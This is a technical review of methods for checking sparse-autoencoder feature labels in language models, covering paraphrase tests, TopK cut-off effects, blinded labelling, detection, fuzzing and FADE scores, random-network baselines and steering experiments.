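Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, used paraphrases to check features they had selected using contrasting sentence pairs. They searched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for features related to the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, a Qwen3 model wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, but one ended with a reaction typical of someone who scores high on the trait and the other with a reaction typical of someone who scores low. To qualify, a feature had to fire on at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other, and on at least 20% of one kind.

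Zhang and colleagues chose one feature for each trait, had another Qwen3 model reword all the pairs, and applied the same thresholds. All five features passed. They conclude that the features have semantic depth and that their method is robust. The table gives the number of reworded sentences that activated each feature, out of 500 of each kind, and the miss rate.

| Trait | High-scoring reactions | Low-scoring reactions | Miss rate on high-scoring reactions |
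|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 55% |
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 30% |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 11% |
| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 50% |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 58% |

The features still distinguish the two kinds of sentence after rewording, so they don't depend on the exact phrases in the originals. But a feature can pass the thresholds and be an unreliable detector. The agreeableness and openness features missed more than half of the high-scoring reactions, and the openness feature also fired on 23% of the low-scoring ones.

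Testing on rewordings of the pairs used for selection is also weaker than testing on held-out pairs. If the agreeable sentences happened to mention friends more often than the disagreeable ones, the rewordings would too. A proper test would need new situations. The openness pairs came from at most 19 kinds of situation, so even a random holdout would share its kinds of situation with the pairs used for selection.

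The rewordings also kept much of the traits' typical vocabulary. One original reaction contains the phrase "warm, empathetic support", which its paraphrase replaces with "gentle, understanding encouragement". In the original texts, the agreeableness feature was often most active on tokens such as "gently", "empathy", "warm" and "compassion". A feature for kind words would probably pass this test as easily as one for agreeableness. To distinguish the two, the researcher could test an agreeable reaction that has no such words, for example "I slept on her floor for a week so she wouldn't be alone."

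The conscientiousness feature is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took the three most active tokens in each high-scoring sentence, and for this feature 86% of them were full stops. Punctuation alone can't explain the result, because the low-scoring sentences also end with full stops and rarely activate the feature. A language model can gather information about a whole sentence at its final punctuation mark, so the feature may respond to conscientious behaviour, to words such as "meticulously", or to something else the sentences share. The active token alone doesn't show which, but a holdout of conscientious sentences without the typical vocabulary could.

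### Misses at the TopK cut-off

A feature can miss a paraphrase even though it still responds to the concept. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *K* highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can drop out because others now score higher, in principle even if its own score is unchanged. Huang and colleagues describe a feature that ranked 128th in an autoencoder that keeps 128, with a score only 0.022 above the cut-off. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it ranked 155th, so its activation was zero.

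A feature can also switch off while it is still among the top *K*. TopK autoencoders often apply ReLU after choosing the top *K*, which sets negative scores to zero. When *K* is large, the scores near the cut-off may already be negative, so a feature's score can drop slightly below zero and still be selected.

Huang and colleagues found that features close to the cut-off were by far the most likely to stop activating. In an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active features closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of those farthest from it. The 128th feature was unusually close, however. In a sample of 49 cases where rare features stopped activating, the median distance above the cut-off was 0.285, about 13 times the distance for the 128th feature.

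When Huang and colleagues raised *K*, the number of features allowed to be active at once, from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Reconstruction improved over the same range. Making the autoencoder wider had little effect. The drop in sensitivity complicates the advice to allow more active features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on mixed features seemed to support.

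Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with sensitivity falling as autoencoders became wider and rising slightly when more features could be active. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Tian and colleagues used new texts similar to the activating passages and tested autoencoders with up to a million features. Huang and colleagues used paraphrases and at most 12,288 features in the experiment that varied width and *K*. They also averaged the model's activations over each text before running the autoencoder, although they had trained it on single tokens. Averaging dilutes a feature that fires strongly on only one or two tokens, which could push it towards the cut-off. Until this is resolved, a labeller should measure a feature's miss rate directly rather than infer it from the autoencoder's width or *K*.

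When a feature in a TopK autoencoder doesn't activate on a paraphrase, the researcher should check its score before the selection step, its rank and the cut-off. If the score is almost as high as on the original text and far above its usual level on unrelated texts, the feature still responds to the concept, and its failure to activate is weak evidence against the label. Someone who monitors only whether the feature is active will still miss the paraphrase, but they could monitor the score instead, using a threshold chosen on separate texts.

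Other designs, including the one Karne tested, give each feature its own threshold, so features can't directly displace one another. Small changes in score can still switch a feature off. In one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, and the median activation was 1.67 times the threshold.

### Side effects of rewriting

Rewriting a sentence to remove one cue also changes many other things. When Claude reworded English sentences in Karne's study, the features active on the last token had an average overlap of 0.63, which means roughly 23% of them changed. A typical text activated about 22 features at one middle layer, so a rewording that native speakers accepted as equivalent would change about five of them. If a suspected uncertainty feature stops activating when someone removes "perhaps", the cause may be the missing word or a change in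 sentence length, formality or grammar.

Rewriting a text with a language model also changes its author. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to distinguish human from machine writing by the features each document activates. One version used the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with no further training of the model or the autoencoders. It reached an AUROC of 0.971 on new documents from the collection it was trained on, and between 0.942 and 0.962 on three other test sets. Using only features whose labels predicted their activations well, it still reached 0.952 on the new documents and between 0.882 and 0.938 on the other sets.

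Together, ordinary features therefore carry a strong signal of machine authorship, even if they have sensible labels about something else. If people wrote the originals and a language model wrote the rewordings, a feature may fire more or less often because of the model's style. For example, a feature for polished, impersonal prose might fire more often on the rewordings, which would hide its failure to respond to the concept. The signal may be weaker when a model has to stay close to an original, however, because the documents in these experiments were not paraphrases of human texts.

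A rewrite can also fail to remove the cue. A model told to avoid "perhaps" may write "possibly", so a feature for hedge words keeps firing and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it tracks uncertainty. Searching the rewrites for a list of cue words catches the obvious cases. If the autoencoder has another feature that reliably detects the cue, the researcher can also check that this feature no longer fires.

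The best control for the side effects of paraphrasing is to have the same model reword each held-out text twice, once with the suspected cue and once without it. For "Perhaps the ferry has left", the versions might be "The ferry has perhaps gone already" and "I don't know if the ferry has gone already." A model wrote both versions and both differ from the original, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the cue. They still differ in grammar, so the comparison needs many pairs with varied constructions. The researcher should also reword texts that contain the cue without the concept in the same two ways, such as a sentence that quotes the word "perhaps". If removing the cue stops the feature from activating on those texts but not on the uncertain ones, the feature responds both to the word and to uncertainty expressed in other ways, and the label should mention both.

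## Labelling and scoring without knowing the expected answer

Suppose two researchers label a feature by reading the same twenty passages, in which people lie, argue and hide. The one who hopes to find a deception feature will probably notice the lying, and the one who hopes to find a fear feature may notice the hiding. If both labels fit all twenty passages, the choice between them depends on what the researcher hoped to find rather than on the feature.

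Galichin and colleagues risked letting their expectations shape the results when they chose their reasoning features by hand, because they already knew what they were looking for. A labeller with no hypothesis can also go wrong if it sees only the top-activating texts, because weaker activations might contradict the obvious label.

A label's score can also be misleading when the same model writes and scores the label. In SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, a language model writes a label and then uses it to predict activations on new texts, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes. The new texts prevent the model from simply repeating answers it has already seen. But if it tends to call a certain kind of passage "narrative tension", it will probably interpret the phrase the same way when it scores the label, while another reader might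 not know what to look for.

### Three kinds of blinding

| Blinding to | Who stays blind | What stays hidden | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis | Whoever writes the label | The concept that the researcher hopes to find | Reading that concept into an ambiguous feature |
| The condition of each text | Whoever judges whether a text contains the concept | Whether the text is an original, a rewording or a control | Judging similar texts differently because of their group |
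| The activations | Whoever predicts where the feature fires | The feature's activation on each text | Stretching the label to fit the known answer |

A study can use one kind of blinding without the others. Tian and colleagues hid the origin of each text from their human raters, which is blinding to condition. Karne was the only judge of the missed Serbian sentences and could see the layer and the alphabet. Automated labelling tools usually hide the activations from the model that makes the predictions, and the prompt contains no hypothesis unless a researcher adds one.

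Only the scorer can work without seeing the activations, because the labeller needs to see where the feature fires to write a label. The texts used for scoring therefore have to be different from the texts used for labelling.

Small details can reveal the hypothesis, such as a file named "deception_candidates" or a prompt worded "Does this feature detect deception?" instead of "What do these passages have in common?" A language model should label each feature in a fresh conversation, because after labelling ten features about lying it may be more likely to label the eleventh the same way.

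### A blinded protocol

The protocol needs an organiser, who knows which features are candidates and takes no part in labelling or scoring.

1. The organiser mixes the candidate features with an equal number of random features that fire about as often, gives each one a code and shuffles them.
2. For each feature, the organiser collects passages from general text and samples the whole activation range. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations.
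3. The labeller, who does not know the hypothesis, writes at least three rival descriptions of each feature: one about wording or grammar, one about genre or subject, and one about meaning.
4. A different person, or a model from another family, uses each description to predict which unseen texts activate the feature. This judge sees neither the activations nor any hint of which description the researcher prefers.
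5. The organiser compares the predictions with the activations, and only then reveals which features were the candidates.

The random features show how often the labeller mentions the concept for features that weren't chosen for it. If a labeller mentions dishonesty for 12 of 20 candidates and none of the 20 random features, the candidates are probably related to dishonesty or to a cue that accompanies it. If it also mentions dishonesty for 9 of the random features, it is doing so almost as often for random features as for candidates.

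The passages should come from general text because the research dataset can reveal what the project is about. If every candidate's passages come from transcripts of a party game about bluffing, even a labeller who has heard nothing about the project will guess its subject.

Asking for rival labels matters because a single label's score gives no basis for comparison. A score of 85% for "people who lie" is less convincing if "characters in novels" scores 95% on the same unseen texts. Those texts must include some on which the rivals make different predictions, or the scores can't separate them.

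### Detection and fuzzing scores

Paulo and colleagues defined two scores that are now common. In detection, the judge reads a label and a whole passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the judge reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

The table shows a detection test of two incomplete labels for an invented feature that fires on the word "was", but only in fairy tales.

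| Passage | Feature | "The word 'was'" predicts | "Fairy tales" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wolf was waiting by the mill. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The princess was asleep in the tower. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The invoice was wrong again on Monday. | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Boil the rice for ten minutes. | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The label "the word 'was'" gets three of the four right, a detection accuracy of 75%. Its precision, the share of its predicted activations that occur, is two out of three. Its recall, the share of real activations it predicts, is two out of two. The label "fairy tales" scores 100% on all three measures.

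In the fuzzing test, the marked tokens are in bold.

| Marked passage | Are the marks right? | "The word 'was'" answers | "Fairy tales" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wolf **was** waiting by the mill. | Yes | Yes | A guess |
| The wolf was waiting by the **mill**. | No | No | A guess |
| The princess **was** asleep in the tower. | Yes | Yes | A guess |
| The princess was **asleep** in the tower. | No | No | A guess |

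Here the label "the word 'was'" gets a perfect score. The label "fairy tales" gives the judge no way to choose among the tokens of a fairy tale, so the judge is right 50% of the time on average. Only a label that combines the two, such as "the word 'was' in fairy tales", does well on both tests. Paulo and colleagues note that labels that name the token but not the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the token is common. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a useful warning of a lexical or contextual confound.

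An average score can hide whether labels are too broad or too narrow. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, scored labels for features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly in one language. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. Average precision was 0.85, but average recall was only 0.64. On the whole, the labels were too narrow, since the activations they predicted were usually real but they missed about a third of all activations.

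Both scores treat a feature as simply on or off. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a test that also accounts for how strongly the feature fires. The judge reads a label and three unseen texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks them. Only a perfect ranking counts, so a random guess succeeds one time in six. In a check with 80 artificial features, they compared each correct description with one that swapped the middle and high activations but left the same texts active. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while on/off scores did so for at most 22. This matters for a feature that fires on both uncertainty and the phrase "I'm not sure", but more strongly on the phrase.

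Across more than 600 autoencoders, accuracy on the ranking test averaged 61.8% for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but unwelcome, because people are most likely to rely on the labels of the dominant features.

### Why the negative examples matter

A scoring set can be so easy that any label passes. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of all tokens. Test texts drawn at random from a large corpus will probably mention neither. A judge given the label "Socrates" will then predict no activation every time and appear perfect, although the label misses half of what the feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of labelling methods by using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but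 this balance doesn't ensure that the non-activating passages are hard to tell from the activating ones.

Suppose a feature that fires on all fiction is wrongly labelled "deception". The label is tested on 100 passages from near the top of the feature's activation range, 95 of which involve a lie, and 100 random web passages on which the feature does not fire, two of which involve a lie. A judge who recognises lies perfectly will make 95 + 98 correct predictions out of 200, for a detection accuracy of 96.5%. The correct label, "fiction", scores only slightly higher, at 100%.

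A crossed set with 50 texts of each kind gives a very different result.

| Texts | Feature | "Deception" predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive fiction | Fires | Fires | 50 |
| Honest fiction | Fires | Silent | 0 |
| Deceptive non-fiction | Silent | Fires | 0 |
| Honest non-fiction | Silent | Silent | 50 |

The accuracy of the label "deception" falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while "fiction" still scores 100%. The scoring set can therefore include the same kinds of control text used to separate fiction from deception by hand.

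In scoring tools, a "negative" is usually a text that does not activate the feature, but to a person testing a concept it is a text that lacks the concept. Confusing the two can leave out the most important texts. If a feature labelled "deception" actually responds to fiction, a tool that searches for hard negatives among non-activating texts can find deceptive non-fiction, which shows that the label predicts activation where there is none. The tool will never find fiction without deception, because such fiction activates the feature. To include it, the researcher has to choose texts by their content or sample enough activating texts to catch some.

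### Two model families testing each other's labels

Delisle and Tan combined a separate judge with harder negatives. They mainly studied a fault in how researchers rank features by importance, but they also tested labels on autoencoders for eight language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct each wrote one-sentence descriptions and predicted activations from the other's. The labelling and scoring texts came from different articles.

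For each feature, the judge saw up to 50 activating examples from across the activation range and 50 random silent ones. The harder test replaced the random silent examples with up to 50 that activated another feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being tested. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight models, with the mean in brackets, using 100 randomly chosen features per model.

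| Labeller | Judge | Random silent texts | Harder silent texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.72 to 0.83 (0.79) | 0.64 to 0.71 (0.68) |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.70 to 0.79 (0.76) | 0.64 to 0.71 (0.68) |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the labels' average advantage over guessing fell by between 30% and 40% on the harder texts. Many labels evidently describe a group of related features better than they describe the feature itself.

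The choice of labeller and judge can matter even more. For the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal did the most damage, the AUROC was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral judged them, and 0.67 when they swapped roles. These features are unusual, because most of them help to rebuild one dominant direction in the model's activations and may have no simple description. Still, testing only one arrangement would have given a misleading impression of how well these labels work. The swap changed both the labeller and the judge, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Separating their effects requires testing every combination, as Zhang and Wang did in a smaller check with two labellers and two judges.

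Delisle and Tan did not have either model score its own labels, so their results don't show how much self-scoring inflates scores. Their texts also came from Wikipedia, which contains little dialogue, few first-person stories and hardly any fiction. A feature that responds to both lying and storytelling could do well on their harder test because the test contains almost no stories.

### FADE's four measures

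A single score can't show why a label fails. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures, each between 0 and 1.

**Clarity** measures whether the label is precise enough to produce activating texts. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researcher compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. If *a*_c is the activation on a text with the concept and *a*_n the activation on a text without it, the score is

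$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

where *P* is the share of all such pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. If that share is 90%, the score is 0.8. Sparse autoencoder features produce many ties at zero, and anyone implementing the formula should count each tie as half. If ties counted as nothing, a feature that never fired would get a perfect 1.

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts from high and low parts of the activation range. A language model rates how fully each text expresses the concept, from 0 to 2, and the calculation leaves out texts rated 1, which express it only partly.

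**Purity** measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept. It ranks the same rated texts by activation and computes the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here *r*ⱼ and *p*ⱼ are the recall and precision when only the top *j* texts count as activating. Suppose four texts, ranked from strongest to weakest activation, are a lie, an honest story, another lie and a recipe. For the label "deception", recall rises to ½ at the first text, where precision is 1, and to 1 at the third, where precision is ⅔. The purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83.

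**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. If *R*₀ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is off, and *R*_max is the largest share at any strength tested, the score is (*R*_max − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀), or zero if that is negative. A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5.

Comparing a feature's scores across the measures can identify the fault. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but is labelled "belt". It scores low on clarity, presumably because texts written from the label describe clothing. Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate it contain the word. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity.

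Purity is the most useful of the four for these confounds. A fiction feature labelled "deception" could score well on clarity, because a language model asked for examples of deception may write short stories, and the comparison texts are random. But the natural texts that activate the feature most strongly would include stories without deception, which would lower its purity.

Puri and colleagues found that simulation scoring, an older method, can miss this fault. It has a model predict the activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. They applied FADE to existing descriptions of 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. The problem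 may be milder for autoencoder features, which respond to unrelated things less often than neurons do.

All the measures depend on a language model's judgement of whether a text contains the concept. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and on 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it. They agreed on only 45% of the partial cases, which is a good reason to leave those cases out. For a concept as difficult as deception, people should check a sample of the ratings.

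### Plausible labels that activate nothing

*SAEExplainer* uses activations to improve labels as well as to test them. It trains a model to propose several labels for a feature, has another language model write texts from each label, and scores each label by the highest activation its texts produce. The label with the highest score is the preferred example in further training. The rejected example is, where possible, the best of the labels that scored clearly lower, so the model learns to avoid descriptions that sound right but don't activate the feature.

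GPT-5 had labelled one feature as third-person singular verbs, but its new label is film titles containing "Hates". A sentence written from the old label, about an analyst who checks the figures and signs a report, produced an activation of 0. A sentence written from the new label produced 12.44, while the highest activation in Neuronpedia's records was 2.97.

In the other case, Neuronpedia's label referred to coding syntax and web development. A sentence about an HTML template produced an activation of 0, while one about the Dart programming language and its core library produced 135.54, well above the recorded maximum of 80.59. The original label had the right general subject but was much too broad.

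A feature's top-activating texts are the ones that activate it most strongly in a particular sample. New texts can activate the feature far more strongly than any in that sample, and another sample might suggest a different label.

*SAEExplainer* reports success rates of 16% to 38% for texts written from Neuronpedia's default labels and 27% to 58% for texts written from its own labels, across six combinations of model and layer. Even texts written from the better labels often failed to activate the feature.

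The method can also reward a label that is too narrow. If a feature fires on the word "hates" anywhere, texts written to match the label "film titles containing 'Hates'" will still activate it, and the label will get a perfect score. A sentence such as "My brother hates coriander" would test whether the feature requires a film title. The published example doesn't include one, so "the word 'hates'" remains a possible label.

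### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

A correct label can still describe something that the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. One version had the model's weights from before training. Two others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

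As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and then predict activations from the labels.

The similarity between fuzzing scores for trained and randomised models depends on model size. In the largest model, the two sets of scores overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models the randomised versions scored lower, and an earlier study of a one-layer model also found a clear gap between trained and random weights.

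One explanation, suggested by the control, is that even a random network turns the same token into a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for the word "wait" from a network that has learned nothing about waiting or reasoning. The label "the word 'wait'" will then score well and be correct. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, so their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

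A high score therefore shows that a label predicts activation, not that the model has computed a concept. The study doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. They object to using an average score as proof.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained three versions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. One kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, one did the same with the encoder's patterns, and one kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The automated labelling score was 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for full training, in a single run.

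The partly fixed version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, meaningful direction, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even allowing for this, a gap of 0.03 is too small to show that full training found better concepts.

Features from a randomised copy of the model can also serve as decoys in the blinded protocol. They should mostly respond to particular tokens, so a labeller who calls one "uncertainty" is probably mistaking a response to a word for a response to a concept. The share of decoys given such labels roughly indicates how often the labeller makes this mistake with the real candidates.

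### What blinding cannot repair

Blinding removes errors caused by the researcher's expectations, but not those caused by the labeller's own habits or the choice of texts. For example, one of Neuronpedia's labelling models described "Hates" in film titles as third-person verbs, even though it had no hypothesis to confirm.

If every passage a blind labeller sees shows a fictional character lying, an accurate label would be something like "characters in stories deceiving each other". But the feature could be responding to fiction, deception or both. A second blind labeller will give a similar label, and their agreement is evidence about what the passages contain, not about which property the feature responds to. Only texts that separate the two properties, such as fiction without deception and deception outside fiction, can show which it is.

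A labeller may also miss a property that all the texts share. Andrylie and colleagues show two features selected for firing mainly on English. One label describes conversational fragments and the other describes structural elements of formal writing, but neither mentions English. If the scoring texts are all English too, omitting the language from a label does not lower its score.

None of the studies discussed here compared labels from informed and blind labellers for the same features, so it is unknown how much blinding helps. A simple experiment would be to give several labellers the same passages, tell half of them that the project concerns deception, and count how often each half writes a label about deception. A judge who doesn't know which half wrote which labels could then score them all on a crossed set. If the informed half writes "deception" more often but no more accurately, the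 difference in frequency is the effect of expectation.

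## What steering can and cannot show about a label

In the tests described so far, a researcher changes the text and records the feature's activity. In steering, the researcher changes the feature's contribution to the model and reads what the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, use this formula (with the symbols adapted):

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2}$$

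As before, **x** is the residual-stream vector and **d**ᵢ is the direction that feature *i* writes into the model. Dividing **d**ᵢ by its length lets the coefficient *c* set the length of the added vector. A positive *c* amplifies the feature and a negative *c* suppresses it. The vector is added at every token of the prompt and the answer.

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector **x**. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore less than 1% of the average length in Qwen but more than a quarter of it in Llama. Other studies set the strength as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation.

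A label written from activating texts describes what a feature responds to, while steering tests what the feature's direction does to the output. These can differ: some of the plural-noun features in Pythia-70M, for example, fired on plural nouns without affecting the verb. Making the model produce a concept by adding a feature therefore does not prove that the label is right, though researchers usually infer that it does.

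Steering also puts the model in an unusual state. It keeps a feature on at every token, although most features are active on very few. A large negative coefficient can push the value along the feature's direction below zero, which the feature can't do by itself if its activations are never negative.

### When a single word produces the effect

Suppose a feature labelled "reconsideration" responds only to "wait", and its direction only makes the model more likely to write "wait". A researcher amplifies it while the model solves a mathematics problem. The model writes "wait" more often, and then writes a second check because one usually follows "wait" in reasoning text. The solution gets longer and may correct a mistake. These effects all fit the label "reconsideration", although the feature directly increased only the use of "wait".

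Ma and colleagues use "wait" to illustrate this gap, but they did not measure it. Two more runs could measure it. In one, the researcher does not steer the feature but inserts "wait" into the solutions as often as steering produced it. If the solutions lengthen by the same amount, the word is enough to explain the effect. In the other, the researcher steers the feature but prevents the model from writing "wait" or close substitutes such as "hmm". If the model still checks its work more often than without steering, the feature affects more than those words.

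### One feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that testing a feature alone at one typical strength covers only one cell of a larger grid. Their grid varies both the steering strength and the target, which can be a single feature, several features together, or a random direction.

One steering experiment tested a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Its top-activating texts often began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". The model answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at every steering strength.

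| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety | Intact answers | Flagged by loop detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% | 0% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% | 2.1% |

Word variety is the ratio of different words to total words, relative to the unsteered answers. An intact answer repeats no five-word sequence and has an unadjusted ratio above 0.60.

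When the feature was amplified at +500, a contemplative voice replaced many of the disclaimers, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection," and introspective vocabulary rose from 0.62 to 15.2 words per 100. If the label were right, amplifying the feature should not remove disclaimers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature's behaviour around its normal strength, and that amplifying the same direction produces a different kind of text.

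The absence of disclaimers at +1000 is weak evidence, because none of those answers was intact. The change of voice at +500 is clearer, but only 12 of the 96 answers were intact. At −500, where most answers were intact, the disclaimer rate fell only modestly.

The original label may also have been wrong. Two blind labellers, both instances of Claude Opus 4.7, read the four texts that activated the feature most. Both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers, although half the texts began with one. If "introspective reflection" is the better label, amplifying the feature should produce a contemplative voice. The experiment would then have revealed a bad label rather than a feature that changes its role.

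Suppressing a feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner text. At a coefficient of −200, 88.9% of answers were intact and word variety was 0.98 of the baseline. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written mainly as "we" instead of "I" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Suppression changed the style more than it removed the concept, since most answers used "we" and still contained a disclaimer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, however, describe the collective voice as replacing the disclaimer.

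Even a consistent response to steering doesn't confirm a feature's label. Amplifying a Qwen feature labelled "humans creating art" raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 50% to 98.6%, so the feature influences philosophical vocabulary, which its label doesn't cover.

The team also searched Qwen's 50 highest-ranked features for similar changes of voice. Their rule flagged one, but steering with it produced strings of comma-separated words. They did not estimate how common such changes are, because Qwen's output was already repetitive at the strengths that altered its style.

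### Why common checks missed degraded text

The loop detector flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. An answer that keeps repeating "I ponder on the nature of self-examination" meets none of these conditions, so the detector flagged nothing at +500, even though seven out of eight answers there failed the stricter test.

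Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the assumption that broken text will be surprising. This check can mislead because repeated phrases are easy to predict and a real change of style is hard to predict. The comma-separated strings were 1.3 times as surprising as normal text, below the team's limit of 2, so they passed. The contemplative answers scored 6.8 and failed.

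Measuring word variety catches repeated phrases but can miss other damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed one set of three unrelated features, word variety rose to 1.17 times the baseline even though the loop detector flagged 54.2% of the outputs. Researchers therefore need both checks, and should compare passages of equal length because longer texts repeat more words. Neither check replaces human ratings, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not collect.

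### Random directions

Since random steering had a large effect in Luikham's deception experiments, researchers should compare each feature with random directions of matched strength.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for a "philosophy-of-mind" feature alone and for that feature together with the disclaimer feature and one labelled "wonder/cosmos". They chose strengths that distorted the residual-stream vector by similar amounts. In both cases the steered vector was 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as the original and had a cosine similarity of 0.64 to it. The prompts included open-ended questions and practical tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

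| What was steered | Flagged by loop detector | Word variety | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature, −1000 | 4.4% | 0.65 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 8.5% | 0.65 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Three features together, −500 | 4.2% | 0.56 | 7 of 72 |

Placeholder text keeps the layout of a recipe or set of instructions but fills it with invented codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+". It was far more common when the three features were suppressed together than when random directions were used, so the kind of damage depends on the direction of the push and not just its size. But the random directions reduced word variety as much as the philosophy feature did, and without that comparison a researcher might have attributed all of the loss to the feature.

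The study did not test steering in random directions on the questions about the model's identity, so it can't show how many disclaimers random steering of the same strength would have removed.

Random directions can also be too weak a control. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with them left word variety at 90% of the baseline on practical tasks, while suppressing a single feature at a similar strength reduced it to 27%. A model may be more sensitive to directions it uses, so steering unrelated features that are active on the same prompts is a stricter comparison. The team ran this comparison in Qwen with five other sets of three features, and none of the 360 outputs contained placeholder text.

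### A steering test without these controls

Ma and colleagues steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with three of their supposed reasoning features. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text, then tested the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| What was steered | GPQA accuracy | AIME problems solved |
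|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 8 |
| Feature 1053 | 13.6% | 6 |
| Feature 0 | 20.2% | 3 |
| Feature 578 | 33.3% | 8 |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, and its main text describes them as minimal changes or degradations. "Minimal" is a poor description of the result for feature 1053, where the model's GPQA score fell by almost two thirds. The AIME result for the same feature is much less informative, because the score fell by only two problems.

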